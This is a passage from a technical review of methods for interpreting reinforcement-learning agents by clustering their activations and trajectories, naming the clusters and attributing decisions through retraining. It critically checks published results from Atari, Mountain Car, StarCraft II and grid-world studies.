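Zahavy and colleagues instead started from the network's activations and used game features to interpret them. For each game, they recorded the last hidden layer's 512 activations for 120,000 states, reduced them to 50 dimensions with PCA and applied t-SNE. They then coloured the resulting map by features such as oxygen or the number of divers aboard, and clicked on points to see the corresponding screens.

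In Seaquest, the map divided mainly by oxygen level and by whether the submarine had a diver aboard, although the diver display takes up only a few pixels. But the agent's estimates of future reward did not rise when it had a diver aboard, and saliency maps suggested that it sometimes mistook divers for enemies and shot at them. This division therefore does not show that the agent had learned to rescue divers.

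Zahavy and colleagues also studied Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. A good strategy is to dig a tunnel at one side so that the ball bounces above the wall. Three clusters showed the agent digging, and every path from them to the later clusters went through one point on the map, where the agent finished the tunnel. Another cluster came from a bug that let the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states high values, as it did states with a finished tunnel, so Zahavy and colleagues inferred that it represented the game's dynamics and not only the pixels.

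But the position of the ball is also visible in the pixels. *Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (2024) argues that in a few Atari games with fixed scenery, it is hard to tell whether states cluster because they look alike or because they mean the same thing to the agent. It therefore studied agents in Procgen, a set of games that generates new levels, so the same kind of situation appears with different scenery.

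To automate the grouping, Zahavy and colleagues applied a modified k-means to the t-SNE coordinates and the network's value estimate. It assigned each state to a cluster using the positions of its neighbours in time as well as its own, so that clusters would last for several steps. Because the method used t-SNE coordinates, t-SNE's distortions affected the clusters. None of 10,000 models built from random clusters scored better than the chosen one, but this is weak evidence because one of the scores was the quantity that k-means minimises, on which random clusters will nearly always do badly.

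A more informative experiment tested whether the agent's moves between clusters could predict how a game would end. Zahavy and colleagues built the model from 100 games and applied it to 60 others, stopping a game once the agent's moves looked more like those of its worst games than its best. The games they did not stop had average rewards 36% above the average of all the test games in Breakout, 20% in Seaquest and 4.7% in Pacman. The agent didn't play any better, because the gain came from leaving out games that were going badly, but its moves between clusters did help predict the outcome.

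### Paths through a policy's activations

*Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering* (Remman and Lekkas, 2024) clusters whole paths through activation space. The agent controlled Mountain Car, in which a weak car has to climb out of a valley and often needs to back up the opposite slope first to gain speed. The agent received 100 points for reaching the top and lost one for each step before that. Remman and Lekkas ran the trained policy from 100 combinations of position and velocity, and recorded the 64 activations of the second-to-last layer at each step.

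They then reduced the 64 dimensions to 13 with *PaCMAP* (Pairwise Controlled Manifold Approximation Projection). PaCMAP arranges points by minimising a weighted sum over three kinds of pairs, in which each pair's term depends on the squared distance between its two points in the new space.

- **Near neighbours** contribute d/(10 + d), which pulls them together, mostly at short range.
- **Mid-near pairs** contribute d/(10,000 + d), which pulls over much longer distances and preserves the overall layout. To find one, the algorithm draws six random points and takes the second closest.
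- **Points that are not neighbours** contribute 1/(1 + d), which pushes them apart if they come too close.

Remman and Lekkas did the grouping with TRACLUS, which cuts each path where its course changes sharply and clusters the resulting line segments with a variant of DBSCAN. Two segments count as close if they lie near each other and point in similar directions. TRACLUS labelled many segments as noise, and Remman and Lekkas assigned these to the nearest clusters.

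Without PaCMAP, they got 17 clusters, some of which mixed accelerating left with accelerating right. Using PaCMAP gave them 42, which they considered more meaningful. That judgement is hard to assess because they had chosen the PaCMAP setting whose two-dimensional plot separated the data most clearly. The number of clusters also depends on the task and the analyst's settings. *Learning from the Test* (2026) grouped entire runs by their sequences of states and found fewer patterns when it cut the tree of clusters higher. For Walker2D, a simulated two-legged robot, hundreds remained even at the highest cut it reported.

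Remman and Lekkas looked most closely at states where the car has barely enough energy to reach the top directly. Two runs began in a cluster they interpreted as accelerating right to climb the hill. One car kept going, but the other turned back partway to gain speed. Forcing the first action to be full acceleration to the left raised that second run's total reward from 17 to 22, so the car arrived five steps sooner. Another run began in a cluster where the agent switches direction. Forcing its first three actions to be full acceleration to the right raised its reward from 37 to 41.

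These are real weaknesses in the policy, but each gain comes from one starting state and hand-picked actions. The clusters also may not have been necessary. The state in Mountain Car is only two numbers, position and velocity, which fully determine this policy's activations, so an analyst could have found the same faults by trying different first actions across a grid of starting states. Remman and Lekkas accept that knowledge of the task would have been enough here.

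### Structure that training did not create

Activations can form an orderly pattern before an agent has learned anything. In *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks*, McInroe, Spurrier and colleagues (2021) trained simulated robot arms to pick up objects. Some policies received camera images, and others received embeddings from an encoder trained beforehand. In PCA plots of the trained networks' activations, states with similar rewards lay close together. An untrained network with random weights showed much the same pattern when it received the embeddings, but not when it received raw images, so the pattern must have come from the encoder. Anyone who clusters activations should therefore repeat the analysis on an untrained copy of the network, as Jaderberg and colleagues did for their logistic regressions.

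Tidy clusters do not guarantee a sensible policy either. In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks*, Annasamy and Sycara (2019) built cluster centres into the network, one for each combination of an action and an expected return. In Ms. Pac-Man, the states formed neat clusters around these centres, whereas those of an ordinary network were hard to separate. Annasamy and Sycara then placed an extra pellet next to a route the agent had followed in training. The agent did not eat it and repeated the old route with high confidence. A label such as "collecting pellets" would have fitted recordings of the agent's play, even though the agent was largely replaying a memorised path.

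Few studies cluster activations, and Saulières lists only three works that visualise an agent's internal representations. The groups that appear can depend on the network's design. *Investigating Action Encodings in Recurrent Neural Networks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared agents whose memory combined the previous action with other information by multiplication or by addition. On t-SNE maps, the multiplicative agent's internal states came to group mostly by the state of the environment, regardless of the action taken, while the additive agent's still separated by action after 500,000 steps.

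Training also changes the activation space, so a cluster may move or split even if behaviour stays the same. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026), which clusters the internal states of a language model, avoids this by passing all later outputs through a frozen copy of the original model. This makes the measurements comparable over time, but the frozen copy is then a separate encoder, so the measurements show how the original model represents the new behaviour.

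Some studies describe clusters of external states in terms meant for internal representations. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (2026) recorded 5,000 states of HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, and projected them onto a plane with UMAP, a method related to t-SNE. It found ten clusters that followed one another in a nearly regular cycle, and discussed whether they are phases "internally acquired by the policy". Yasui, Matuki and Sato (2026), in *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies*, added actions, next states and next actions to the input and studied several robots. These clusters can describe a gait well, but a running body repeats its positions whatever computation controls it, so a cycle in its states is not evidence of a matching cycle in the network.

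## How do clusters get their names?

A clustering algorithm returns unnamed groups of segments. Usually a researcher watches a few segments from a cluster and writes a phrase that fits them, though a language model can also do this. Researchers can also fix a vocabulary in advance, with entries such as "the enemy has no defenders" and "the ground units attack", and have a program search for the combination of entries that best describes the cluster. The program's descriptions are clumsier, but anyone can count how often they are true.

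### Naming by eye

In their three main environments, Deshmukh and colleagues find 10 clusters for a grid world, 8 for Seaquest and 10 for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They illustrate three named clusters from each. The grid-world names are "Achieving Goal in Top right corner", "Mid-grid journey to goal" and "Falling into lava". The HalfCheetah names are "Forward Stride", "Jumping on Hind Leg" and "Running with Head Down". The names suit the pictures beside them, but the other 19 clusters have no pictures.

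Some of those 19 clusters account for more decisions than the illustrated ones. In the grid world, the method attributed half of the decisions it examined to one cluster without a picture and an eighth to another. The rest went to "Mid-grid journey to goal", and none went to the other two named clusters. The three illustrated clusters accounted for about two-thirds of the decisions in Seaquest and 40% in HalfCheetah. For Breakout, Deshmukh and colleagues instead chose the two clusters, out of 11, with the most decisions, and named them "corner shot from the right" and "depletion of life". Choosing by number of decisions is better when a paper can show only a few clusters.

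Hand-picked examples are also weak evidence that the clusters in general correspond to behaviours. Suppose the clusters were arbitrary, and a viewer had a one-in-three chance of finding a convincing name for each. A researcher with ten clusters would have a 70% chance of finding at least three with convincing names. If the researcher instead drew three clusters at random before looking, the chance that all three had convincing names would be about 4%.

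Rishav and colleagues named every cluster, so readers can see which names are weak. In Seaquest, three clusters are called "exploration variety" and one is called "transition stage", so four of the ten names don't pick out a recognisable behaviour. In the grid world, two of the twelve clusters are called "transition stage" and five more have names like "exploration around corners" and "continuous exploration (not stuck)". Rishav and colleagues attribute the exploration names to the recordings, which came from partly trained agents that still explored a lot. That may be right, but "exploration" is also a natural word for any movement whose purpose the viewer can't see.

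One HalfCheetah cluster is named "Initial states of sequence", which describes a position in the recording rather than a behaviour. The encoder uses only the current and earlier steps, so it has almost no history at the start of a sequence, and this alone might make the codes for those steps similar. Another cluster is listed as "Running on hind legs", but a caption in the same preprint describes the robot as running on its front legs. In the grid world, Rishav and colleagues single out one cluster as hard to verify by eye, but it still has a definite name, "Stuck at obstacle/wall".

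Interpretability also influenced the clusters themselves, because Rishav and colleagues considered it when they tuned λ, the weight on distance in their graph. Deshmukh and colleagues chose the length of their segments partly for the quality of the clustering. If meaningless clusters happened to look interpretable at 30% of settings, someone who tried five independent settings would have an 83% chance of finding at least one that looked good. Neighbouring values of λ give similar graphs, so the chance would be lower than 83%, but tuning would still raise it above 30%. One could get evidence from the names by choosing λ using some of the recordings and then testing whether people can name the clusters in the others.

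### Actions, events and goals

Some names also take more evidence to check than others. "Moving left" describes an action, which we can check with only a log of the agent's commands. "Agent killed" describes something that happens to the agent, so checking it also requires a record of the game. That name doesn't explain any decision, since nobody supposes that the agent was trying to die.

"Home base defence", one of the behaviours in the Capture the Flag study, describes a goal. Recordings may show an agent standing in its base while its flag stays safe, but the agent could be there because an opponent has just tagged it and sent it back. If it is defending, it should respond to intruders and stop guarding the base when the flag is somewhere else. A name that describes a goal therefore implies how the agent would act in situations that may never appear in the cluster.

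The wording can shift from one kind of name to another. Deshmukh and colleagues call a Seaquest cluster "Submarine Bursts" in a figure, but in the text they say the submarine bursts because it hit an enemy, which adds a cause. Rishav and colleagues use the name "Firing randomly from same location", which implies that the shots don't depend on where the targets are. One could check that by comparing how often the agent fires with and without an enemy in line.

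A goal name may rest on very little, as an example from Pong shows. In *Use Bag-of-Patterns Approach to Explore Learned Behaviors of Reinforcement Learning*, Alicioglu and Sun (2024) trained two agents and turned each step of play into a five-letter word. Two letters gave the ball's position, and the others gave the height of the agent's paddle, its action and its reward. The better agent's most frequent word was "ddcbb", which occurred 68 times in one game. It means the ball was at the bottom right, the paddle was in the third of four height bands, and the agent pressed "fire" and got no reward.

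Alicioglu and Sun traced the play back six steps from frequent words like this one and found five common paths of the ball. On the most common path, the agent kept its paddle still and the ball came to it. They named this strategy "defensive mode". But the agent won 18 of its 21 points on this path in one game and 20 of 21 in another, so "attacking" would fit at least as well, and "waiting" would cover everything they observed.

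### Naming by formula

Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, named clusters with logical formulas instead of a viewer's phrases. Their agents fought battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. One agent, an "expert", followed six rules that the researchers had written, so they could compare the formulas with those rules.

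In each battle, the agent has 250 steps to destroy an enemy command centre at the top of the map. Three lanes lead there, each with a 50% chance of being blocked by impassable terrain. Siege tanks guard the command centre in half of the battles. Two defended buildings stand halfway up the map, and capturing one usually brings reinforcements. The most valuable building is the Starport, which gives the agent aircraft that can cross the terrain and that no enemy unit can shoot down.

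Three agents each played 1,000 battles: the expert, an agent trained by reinforcement learning, and an agent that acted at random. A program described every step using 51 features. Of these, 25 were conditions, such as whether the command centre had defenders, and 26 concerned actions and movements. Sequeira and colleagues chose the groups of units for these features using "domain knowledge and the expert policy". The features therefore suited the expert's rules from the start, an advantage one wouldn't have with an unknown agent.

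They embedded whole battles instead of segments. For each condition, the embedding contains a discounted count,

Σₜ 0.99ᵗ fₜ,

where fₜ is 1 if the condition holds at step t and 0 if it doesn't, so early occurrences count for more. For each ordered pair of action features u and v, it contains the average of e^−(m − l) over all pairs of steps l < m where u holds at l and v holds at m. A gap of one step contributes 0.37 and a gap of five steps less than 0.01, so this measure mostly registers actions in quick succession. The expert's battles produced 60 numbers for conditions and 4,119 for pairs of actions. Since all of them were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the action patterns probably dominated the distances.

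Sequeira and colleagues then applied hierarchical clustering with complete linkage to 900 battles for each of the two non-random agents. They chose the number of clusters k with the Caliński–Harabasz score,

[B / (k − 1)] / [W / (n − k)],

where n is the number of battles, B measures how far apart the cluster centres are, and W measures how widely the battles scatter around their own centres. Of all the options from 2 to 10 clusters, four scored highest for both agents.

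To describe a cluster, a program filled in two templates from *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about order in time.

- **Condition–action:** at some point condition C holds, and from the next step the agent does A for at least a share r of a period of length d.
- **Action–goal:** at some point the agent starts doing A, and it does A for at least a share r of the time until G becomes true.

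The program tried the features in each position with different values of r and d. If a formula is true of a share p of the battles in the cluster and a share q of the random agent's battles, its score is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

provided that p is at least q, and zero otherwise. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probabilities are. A formula that is equally common in both sets scores zero, even if it is true of every battle.

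For example, one of the expert's formulas is true of a battle if, at some point, the command centre has no defenders and the ground units target it continuously for the next 60 steps. The formula is true of 78% of the battles in its cluster and 1% of the random agent's battles, which gives it a score of 3.13.

The score depends heavily on whether the random agent ever satisfied the formula. Because ln(p/q) is infinite when q is zero, the program replaces zero with a tiny number. The highest score in the results is 23.03, which corresponds to a replacement value of one in ten billion. If one random battle in 1,000 had satisfied the same formula, its score would have been about 6.9. In one of the expert's clusters, the program paired "the ground units do nothing for 200 steps" with several conditions. The version that begins with a defended command centre is true of 34% of the battles and scores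 7.27. The version that begins with no Starport is true of 44% but scores only 1.76, because a few random battles also satisfied it.

### Did the formulas recover the expert's rules?

The table lists the expert's rules in order of priority, with the closest of the published formulas for each.

| Expert's rule | Closest formula | True in its cluster | True of random agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
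| 1. If the centre lane is open and the command centre undefended, attack it | No defenders, then ground units target the command centre for 60 steps | 78% | 1% |
| 2. If there are aircraft, attack the command centre with them alone | Aircraft present, then aircraft target the command centre for 60 steps | 100% | 0% |
| 3. If there is a Starport with weaker defenders, attack it | None | | |
| 4. If the path is clear and the command centre's defenders are weaker, attack it | Costlier army than the enemy's, then ground units target the command centre for 50 steps | 2% | 0% |
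| 5. If another building has weaker defenders, attack it | None | | |
| 6. Otherwise do nothing | No Starport, then ground units do nothing for 200 steps | 44% | 0% |

The formulas match the rules only partly, although Sequeira and colleagues see "a good match". They recover the attack with aircraft well. They recover only half of the first rule's condition, omitting the open lane even though the vocabulary had a feature for obstacles. For the last rule, they capture the idleness but need particular conditions in place of "otherwise".

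Relative strength hardly appears in the formulas, although three of the rules depend on it. The formula closest to rule 4 is true of only 2% of its cluster, or about five battles. No formula in this vocabulary could state rule 4 exactly, because the feature compares the total cost of the two armies, while the expert's rule depends on how well its unit types match up against particular defenders. The published results give only the three best conditions for each cluster, so a longer list might include something closer to rules 3 and 5.

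One of the action–goal formulas is true of every battle in its cluster but explains the behaviour poorly. Read literally, it means that the ground units do nothing until aircraft appear. But capturing the Starport is what produces the aircraft, not the idling. In this template, a "goal" is only something that became true after an action, so even a single idle step just before the aircraft arrive is enough. Sequeira and colleagues interpret the formula as showing that the ground units stay out of the fight while the aircraft attack. That is true of the expert, but the formula only describes what happens before the aircraft appear.

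The comparison with a random agent also does little to test the conditions. An agent that picks a new action at every step will almost never target one building for 60 steps, so a formula about such an attack will score well with nearly any condition that is common in the cluster. It would be better to compare the expert's behaviour when the condition holds with its behaviour when it doesn't. If the expert attacked defended command centres just as readily, "no defenders" would not belong in the description.

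### The trained agent and a cluster of two battles

The trained agent destroyed the command centre in 13% of its battles, compared with 52% for the expert and 4% for the random agent. The trained agent's four clusters contained 535, 158, 2 and 205 battles. Sequeira and colleagues suggest that the number of clusters can indicate how many strategies an agent uses, but they decline to draw conclusions from the cluster of two battles, which is unlikely to represent a strategy.

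Naming by eye and naming by formula gave different impressions of the largest cluster. In the replays, the agent's units usually tried to capture a building and then wandered around the centre of the map, apparently avoiding the enemy. In one of the cluster's formulas, the ground units target the command centre when no Hellions, a type of enemy vehicle, are present. This formula is true of 79% of the cluster's battles and 24% of the random agent's. Because d is zero, giving the order for a single step is enough, so an agent could satisfy the formula and still spend nearly the whole battle wandering.

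Sequeira and colleagues conclude that the wandering was indecision and not a learned strategy, because the search would have found a formula for a learned strategy. This follows only if 51 features and two templates can express every strategy the agent might have learned.

The formulas for the clusters of 2 and 205 battles also seem to have been swapped. A formula can be true of only 0%, 50% or 100% of a two-battle cluster, but the formulas listed for that cluster have rates such as 86%, 93% and 99%, while those listed for the cluster of 205 have only 50% and 100%. The content of the formulas is also consistent with a swap. The agent loses all its units in the replays of the 205 battles, but "no friendly units remain" is listed for the two-battle cluster, with a rate of 100%.

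If so, the published account of how this agent loses uses formulas from the wrong battles. In that account, the agent destroys a building and then approaches the command centre, which is said to be consistent with the replays. The formulas probably describe two battles out of 900. The mistake is easy to make because the story is plausible, and only the percentages reveal it.

### Strategies as sequences of events

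Vadakattu, Blom and Pearce (2023), in *Strategy Extraction in Single-agent Games*, built names from events such as "collect key" and "kill a monster". They started from an outcome that earns a large reward and looked for the events that lead up to it. They trained agents on simple versions of three games, then compared recordings in which the agent reached the outcome with recordings of a random agent that didn't.

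An event's "likelihood" is the share of successful recordings that contain it minus the share of unsuccessful ones that do. If all the successful recordings and 20% of the unsuccessful ones include a power-up, the power-up scores 0.8. The method drops events that score below 0.1 and groups the successful recordings by the events they share, so a recording can belong to several groups. Within each group, it compares the shortest recording with each of the others using a modified version of Smith–Waterman, an algorithm biologists use to find matching stretches of DNA. The matching events, in order, become a candidate strategy.

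Vadakattu and colleagues ran the method 50 times on each game. The table shows the strategies that appeared in at least 60% of the runs. For the door, most of the percentages combine sequences with the same events in different orders.

| Game | Outcome | Events beforehand, with share of runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pacman | Kill one, two or three ghosts | Power-up (100% for each) |
| Dungeon Crawler | Collect key | Gun (100%); sword (100%); kill a monster (100%) |
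| Dungeon Crawler | Kill a monster | Gun (98%); sword (98%); key (88%) |
| Dungeon Crawler | Unlock door | Sword, key, monster (100%); gun, key, monster (94%); key (68%); monster, key (66%); gun, key (60%) |
| Bank Heist | Destroy police car | Rob bank, drop dynamite (100%); rob bank (98%) |
| Bank Heist | Rob a second bank | Rob bank, drop dynamite (100%); rob bank, drop dynamite, destroy police car (62%) |
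| Bank Heist | Rob two banks and destroy a police car | Rob bank, drop dynamite, destroy police car, rob bank (100%) |

The Pacman result is correct, since Pacman can't kill a ghost without a power-up. In Dungeon Crawler, killing a monster requires a weapon and opening the door requires a key. Yet "collect key, kill a monster" appeared in 88% of the runs, and the key doesn't help to kill anything. The simplest correct strategy for the door, "collect key, unlock door", appeared in 68%, less often than the version that also involves getting a sword and killing a monster. A high share of runs therefore shows that the events reliably occur together in successful play, but not that one is needed for the other.

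More recordings didn't solve this. With 10 recordings of each kind, the key's average likelihood for killing a monster was 0.75. It fell to 0.19 with 50 but was 0.22 with 200, still above the cut-off of 0.1. Raising the cut-off wouldn't solve it either. Killing a monster scores 0.75 as a step towards the door, although it isn't needed. The gun and the sword score only about 0.7 as steps towards killing a monster, which requires one of them. Any cut-off high enough to remove the unneeded step would also remove the weapons.

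The cause is again the random agent. A trained agent collects weapons, kills monsters and opens doors more often than a random one, so each of these events looks like a step towards the others. Comparing the trained agent's successes with its own failures would remove much of this effect, though a very good agent may fail too rarely to provide enough recordings.

*MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested descriptions of trained teams by using them as instructions. Each description lists joint actions, how often to repeat them and when to perform them. Teams that followed the descriptions won 93.2% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the original policy. The 31 people surveyed also found the descriptions clear and useful. The win rate is better evidence, because a team following a clear description could still have lost. But the descriptions give the timing of each action, not the conditions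 that prompt it, so they can reproduce a team's success without identifying what the team was responding to.

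## How is a single decision traced to a named cluster?

A named cluster describes a set of segments, so explaining why an agent moved left in one frame takes a further step. To link that decision to a cluster, Deshmukh and colleagues retrain the agent without each cluster in turn and look for the retrained agents that would have acted differently. Rishav and colleagues train a model to imitate the play in each cluster and look for the model that agrees with the agent. Retraining bears on the claim that the agent learned the decision from data of this kind, whereas imitation can support only a claim that the decision resembles the play in a cluster.

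### Retraining without each cluster

Ideally, one would find the smallest set of trajectories whose removal from the training data changes the agent's action. Deshmukh and colleagues use a grid world with only 60 training trajectories, but these form more than a billion billion possible sets, and testing each set would require training a new agent. They therefore remove whole clusters, in five steps.

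1. Encode the trajectories. A sequence model reads every observation, action and reward in a trajectory and outputs a list of numbers for each. The average of these lists is the trajectory's embedding, t.
2. Cluster the embeddings, using X-means.
3. Embed the data set. The program adds up all the trajectory embeddings and turns the total into a single list d of positive numbers that sum to 1. It does this for the full data set and again for each data set with one cluster missing.
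4. Retrain. For each cluster j, the program trains a new policy πⱼ on everything except that cluster, with the same algorithm, initial weights and settings as the original policy π. These new policies are the *explanation policies*.
5. Attribute the decision to one cluster, by comparing actions first and data embeddings second.

The embedding in the third step is

s = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / M, and then d(f) = exp(s(f)/T) / Σ exp(s(g)/T),

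where f is one feature of the embedding, the sum runs over all features g, and M and T are constants.

The fifth step compares each explanation policy's action in the state to be explained with the original action, and attributes the decision to the cluster of the policy whose action differs most. If several policies tie, it chooses the one whose data embedding moved least, by Wasserstein distance, when its cluster was removed. This tie-break is meant to favour the smallest change to the data. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance it moves.

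Finally, the program shows the user three trajectories from the chosen cluster, picked because their context matches the current situation. For one Seaquest frame in which the agent moves left, these trajectories show a submarine lining up with enemies on the left. Because the program selects trajectories for their similarity, they would probably look convincing even if the cluster had little to do with the decision.

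### One cell of the grid world

In the grid world, the agent gains 1 point for reaching a goal, loses 1 for falling into lava and loses 0.1 for every other move. In cell (1,1), the trained agent moves right. Deshmukh and colleagues do not list what the ten explanation policies do there, so this example assumes that the policies trained without clusters 3, 4 and 9 move down and the other seven still move right. If different actions count as 1 apart and identical actions as 0, clusters 3, 4 and 9 tie for the largest difference. Their published data distances, scaled so that the largest is 1, are 0.0111, 0.0042 and 0.1745, so the decision is attributed to cluster 4, which has the smallest. Cluster 9, named "Falling into lava", is not chosen, although removing it changed the action just as much.

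Now suppose that all ten policies still move right. They tie at a difference of zero, so all ten clusters remain candidates, and the rule attributes the decision to cluster 6, which has the smallest data distance, 0.0005. As printed, the rule attributes a decision to a cluster even when removing that cluster, or any other, doesn't change the action.

The published tables show that such cells exist. (This and the other criticisms of the tables below come from arithmetic on the published numbers, not from rerunning the experiments.) The rates at which the explanation policies depart from the original are all multiples of 1/49, which suggests that the comparison covered 49 cells. Removing a cluster changed the action in one to seven of them. The changes add up to 40 across all ten clusters, so in at least nine cells no removal changed the action.

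Cluster 6 received half of the published grid-world attributions. Some of these may have come from cells where every policy agrees, and reporting "no cluster" for such cells would rule this out. The shares are multiples of one eighth, so they probably describe only eight decisions. Four out of eight is compatible with a true share from about 16% to 84%.

Of the three trajectories shown for the real decision at (1,1), one passes through the cell and the others stay far from it. Deshmukh and colleagues infer that distant experiences can significantly influence a decision. That may be true, but they removed the whole cluster at once before retraining, so the trajectory through the cell could have caused the entire change. One could test this by retraining twice, once with only the distant trajectories removed and once with only the nearby ones removed.

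### A small change to the data

The data distance is also an unreliable measure of how much data is removed. Adding the same amount to every feature of s leaves d unchanged, because the extra factor cancels in the formula. Suppose embeddings have two features, and one cluster contains 100 trajectories at (1, 1) while another contains a single trajectory at (3, 0). Removing the 100 trajectories lowers both features of s equally and leaves d unchanged, while removing the single trajectory changes d. The rule would therefore treat the loss of 100 trajectories as the smaller change.

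The distance may also depend on the order of the features. The formula the paper cites applies to distributions along a line. If the program uses feature numbers as positions on that line, moving a weight of 0.1 from feature 1 to feature 2 adds 0.1 to the distance, while moving it to feature 100 adds 9.9, even though the numbering is arbitrary. Publishing the number of trajectories or segments in each cluster would give a simpler measure to compare with this distance.

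### How much does retraining change by itself?

Training a neural network partly depends on chance. Deshmukh and colleagues start every explanation policy from the same weights, but removing data changes which examples the program draws at each training step. The new policy can therefore differ from the original even if the removed examples had no effect on the original. Measuring this variation requires retraining on the unchanged data, and also retraining after removing as many random segments as the cluster contains, but the paper reports neither test.

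In the grid world, retraining seems fairly stable, since at least 42 of the 49 actions stay the same whichever cluster is removed. But some of the changes may mean little. The paper also gives the average loss, by the original policy's estimates, from following each explanation policy instead. If that average covers the same 49 cells, removing cluster 8 changed one action and lowered its estimated value by about 0.04, less than the penalty for a single extra move. The agent may have had two routes of nearly equal value. On the same assumption, cluster 5 received none of the attributions even though removing it changed two actions with a loss of nearly 1 each, roughly the difference between reaching a goal and getting nothing.

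In Seaquest, the explanation policies disagree with the original in 90% to 94% of states, whichever cluster is missing. Two players each choosing uniformly at random among the 18 actions would disagree 94% of the time. The results are similar in Breakout, where the explanation policies disagree with the original in 67% to 76% of states, and two random players choosing among the four actions the game needs would disagree 75% of the time.

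These policies could disagree very often and still be competent, because at most moments in Seaquest it hardly matters whether the submarine fires now or a few frames later. But if nearly any retraining changes nearly every action, a changed action gives almost no information about the missing cluster.

Repeated training would show whether removing a cluster causes the disagreement. If ten agents retrained on the full Seaquest data also disagreed with the original in 92% of states, removing a cluster would have had no detectable effect on this measure. If they disagreed in only 30%, and so did agents trained with random segments removed, the clusters would matter a great deal. For a single decision, an attribution would be credible if, say, nine out of ten agents trained without the cluster chose a different action, compared with two out of ten in each control group.

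### Where the Seaquest attributions go

The table lists the Seaquest clusters in order of data distance. The original policy's estimated value, or expected return from the start of a game, is 86.0. The last column comes from a simple model explained below.

| Cluster removed | Estimated value | Actions changed | Data distance | Share of decisions | Share if behaviour played no part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
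| 5, "Submarine Bursts" | 87.3 | 92.5% | 0.20 | 31.5% | 31.8% |
| 7, "Fighting with Head Out" | 89.2 | 92.5% | 0.31 | 25.8% | 22.3% |
| 0 | 50.9 | 92.5% | 0.48 | 11.3% | 15.6% |
| 4, "Filling Oxygen" | 58.2 | 89.9% | 0.55 | 9.7% | 10.9% |
| 6 | 70.9 | 92.4% | 0.70 | 9.7% | 7.6% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 94.0% | 0.90 | 3.2% | 5.4% |
| 1 | 57.6 | 89.8% | 0.95 | 4.8% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 66.7 | 92.3% | 1.00 | 4.0% | 2.6% |

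Clusters 5 and 7 together receive 57% of the attributions, but removing either of them slightly raised the estimated value. Removing cluster 3, which receives the fewest attributions, reduced the estimated value from 86 to 3. A cluster can shape many decisions without affecting the return, so the attribution shares are hard to read as a ranking of the behaviours the agent most needs.

The paper says the original policy's estimate "matches or exceeds" those of the explanation policies in all three main environments, but the estimates are slightly higher for the policies trained without cluster 5, without cluster 7, and without each of three clusters in HalfCheetah. These increases are small enough to be noise, and the collapse without cluster 3 might come from one failed training run. The values are also the networks' own predictions. Training several policies for each cluster and scoring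 them by playing the game would show which differences are real.

Clusters whose data embeddings are closer to the original strongly tend to have larger shares. A rank correlation compares two orderings and is 1 if they agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. A cluster's share has a rank correlation of 0.92 with the closeness of its data embedding to the original. Its rank correlation with the rate of changed actions is only 0.23, and with the loss of estimated value it is −0.65.

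This could happen even if the behaviours in the clusters played no part, as a simple model shows. Suppose that, at every decision, each cluster has the same 30% chance of being a candidate, meaning that it ties for the largest change of action, and that the candidate with the smallest data distance is chosen. Cluster 5 is then chosen whenever it is a candidate, cluster 7 whenever it is a candidate and cluster 5 is not, and so on down the table. The last column gives the resulting shares, excluding decisions with no candidate. I chose 30% to fit the largest share, but the other seven follow from it. The published shares imply 124 decisions, and with that many, chance alone could easily produce the remaining differences between the model's shares and the published ones.

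The shares therefore give no reason to think that crashes taught this agent more than refuelling did, although the candidates at each decision could still reflect real influences. One could test whether the second part of the rule is producing the ranking, without retraining, by shuffling the data distances among the clusters and applying the rule again. If it is, the largest share would move to whichever cluster received the smallest distance.

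Breakout gives a similar result, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between share and closeness. Cluster 3, "depletion of life", has the largest share at 31%, although removing it changed the fewest actions. "Corner shot from the right" is second at 26%. Deshmukh and colleagues swap these two percentages on their project page. The published shares are consistent with a total of just 42 decisions, so the two clusters differ by two decisions.

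### Which distance between actions?

The rule needs a distance between actions, which the paper assumes but does not define. If the published Seaquest figures describe comparable states, this distance cannot be the simple one from the grid-world example. Cluster 5 has the smallest data distance, so with the simple distance the rule would attribute to it every decision that its removal changed. That is about 93% of decisions, but the paper reports 31.5%.

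Perhaps the program measured the distance between actions by subtracting their code numbers. In the standard Atari numbering, moving right is 3, moving left is 4, and moving right while firing is 11. Moving left would then count as almost the same as moving right, while moving right and firing would count as very different. *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"* notes that the original paper came with code for the grid world, but the choice of distance matters far more in Seaquest. Readers could check the attributions if the paper stated which distance it used and how many clusters tied at each decision.

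In HalfCheetah, each action is a set of six continuous torques, so two policies will practically never differ from the original by exactly the same amount. Without ties to break, the data distance should play no part, and the method no longer favours small changes to the data. It chooses the cluster whose removal changed the torques most.

The HalfCheetah results are partly encouraging. Removing cluster 9, "Forward Stride", changed the torques most on average and reduced the estimated value from 131.5 to 83.6. Cluster 9 also received the second-largest share of attributions, 16%. But the largest share, 20%, went to cluster 7, whose removal changed the torques second-least on average. This could happen if the policy without cluster 7 usually agrees with the original but occasionally differs from it greatly. Publishing the torques for individual decisions would show whether it does.

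Deshmukh and colleagues also support their method by noting that the explanation policies that differ most from the original policy tend to choose actions that the original rates as poor. The rank correlation between the two measures is 0.95 in HalfCheetah but only about 0.25 in Seaquest. We should also expect a positive correlation from any method, because the original policy is trained to choose actions it rates highly, and the ratings can differ only where the two policies choose different actions.

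### Two learning algorithms

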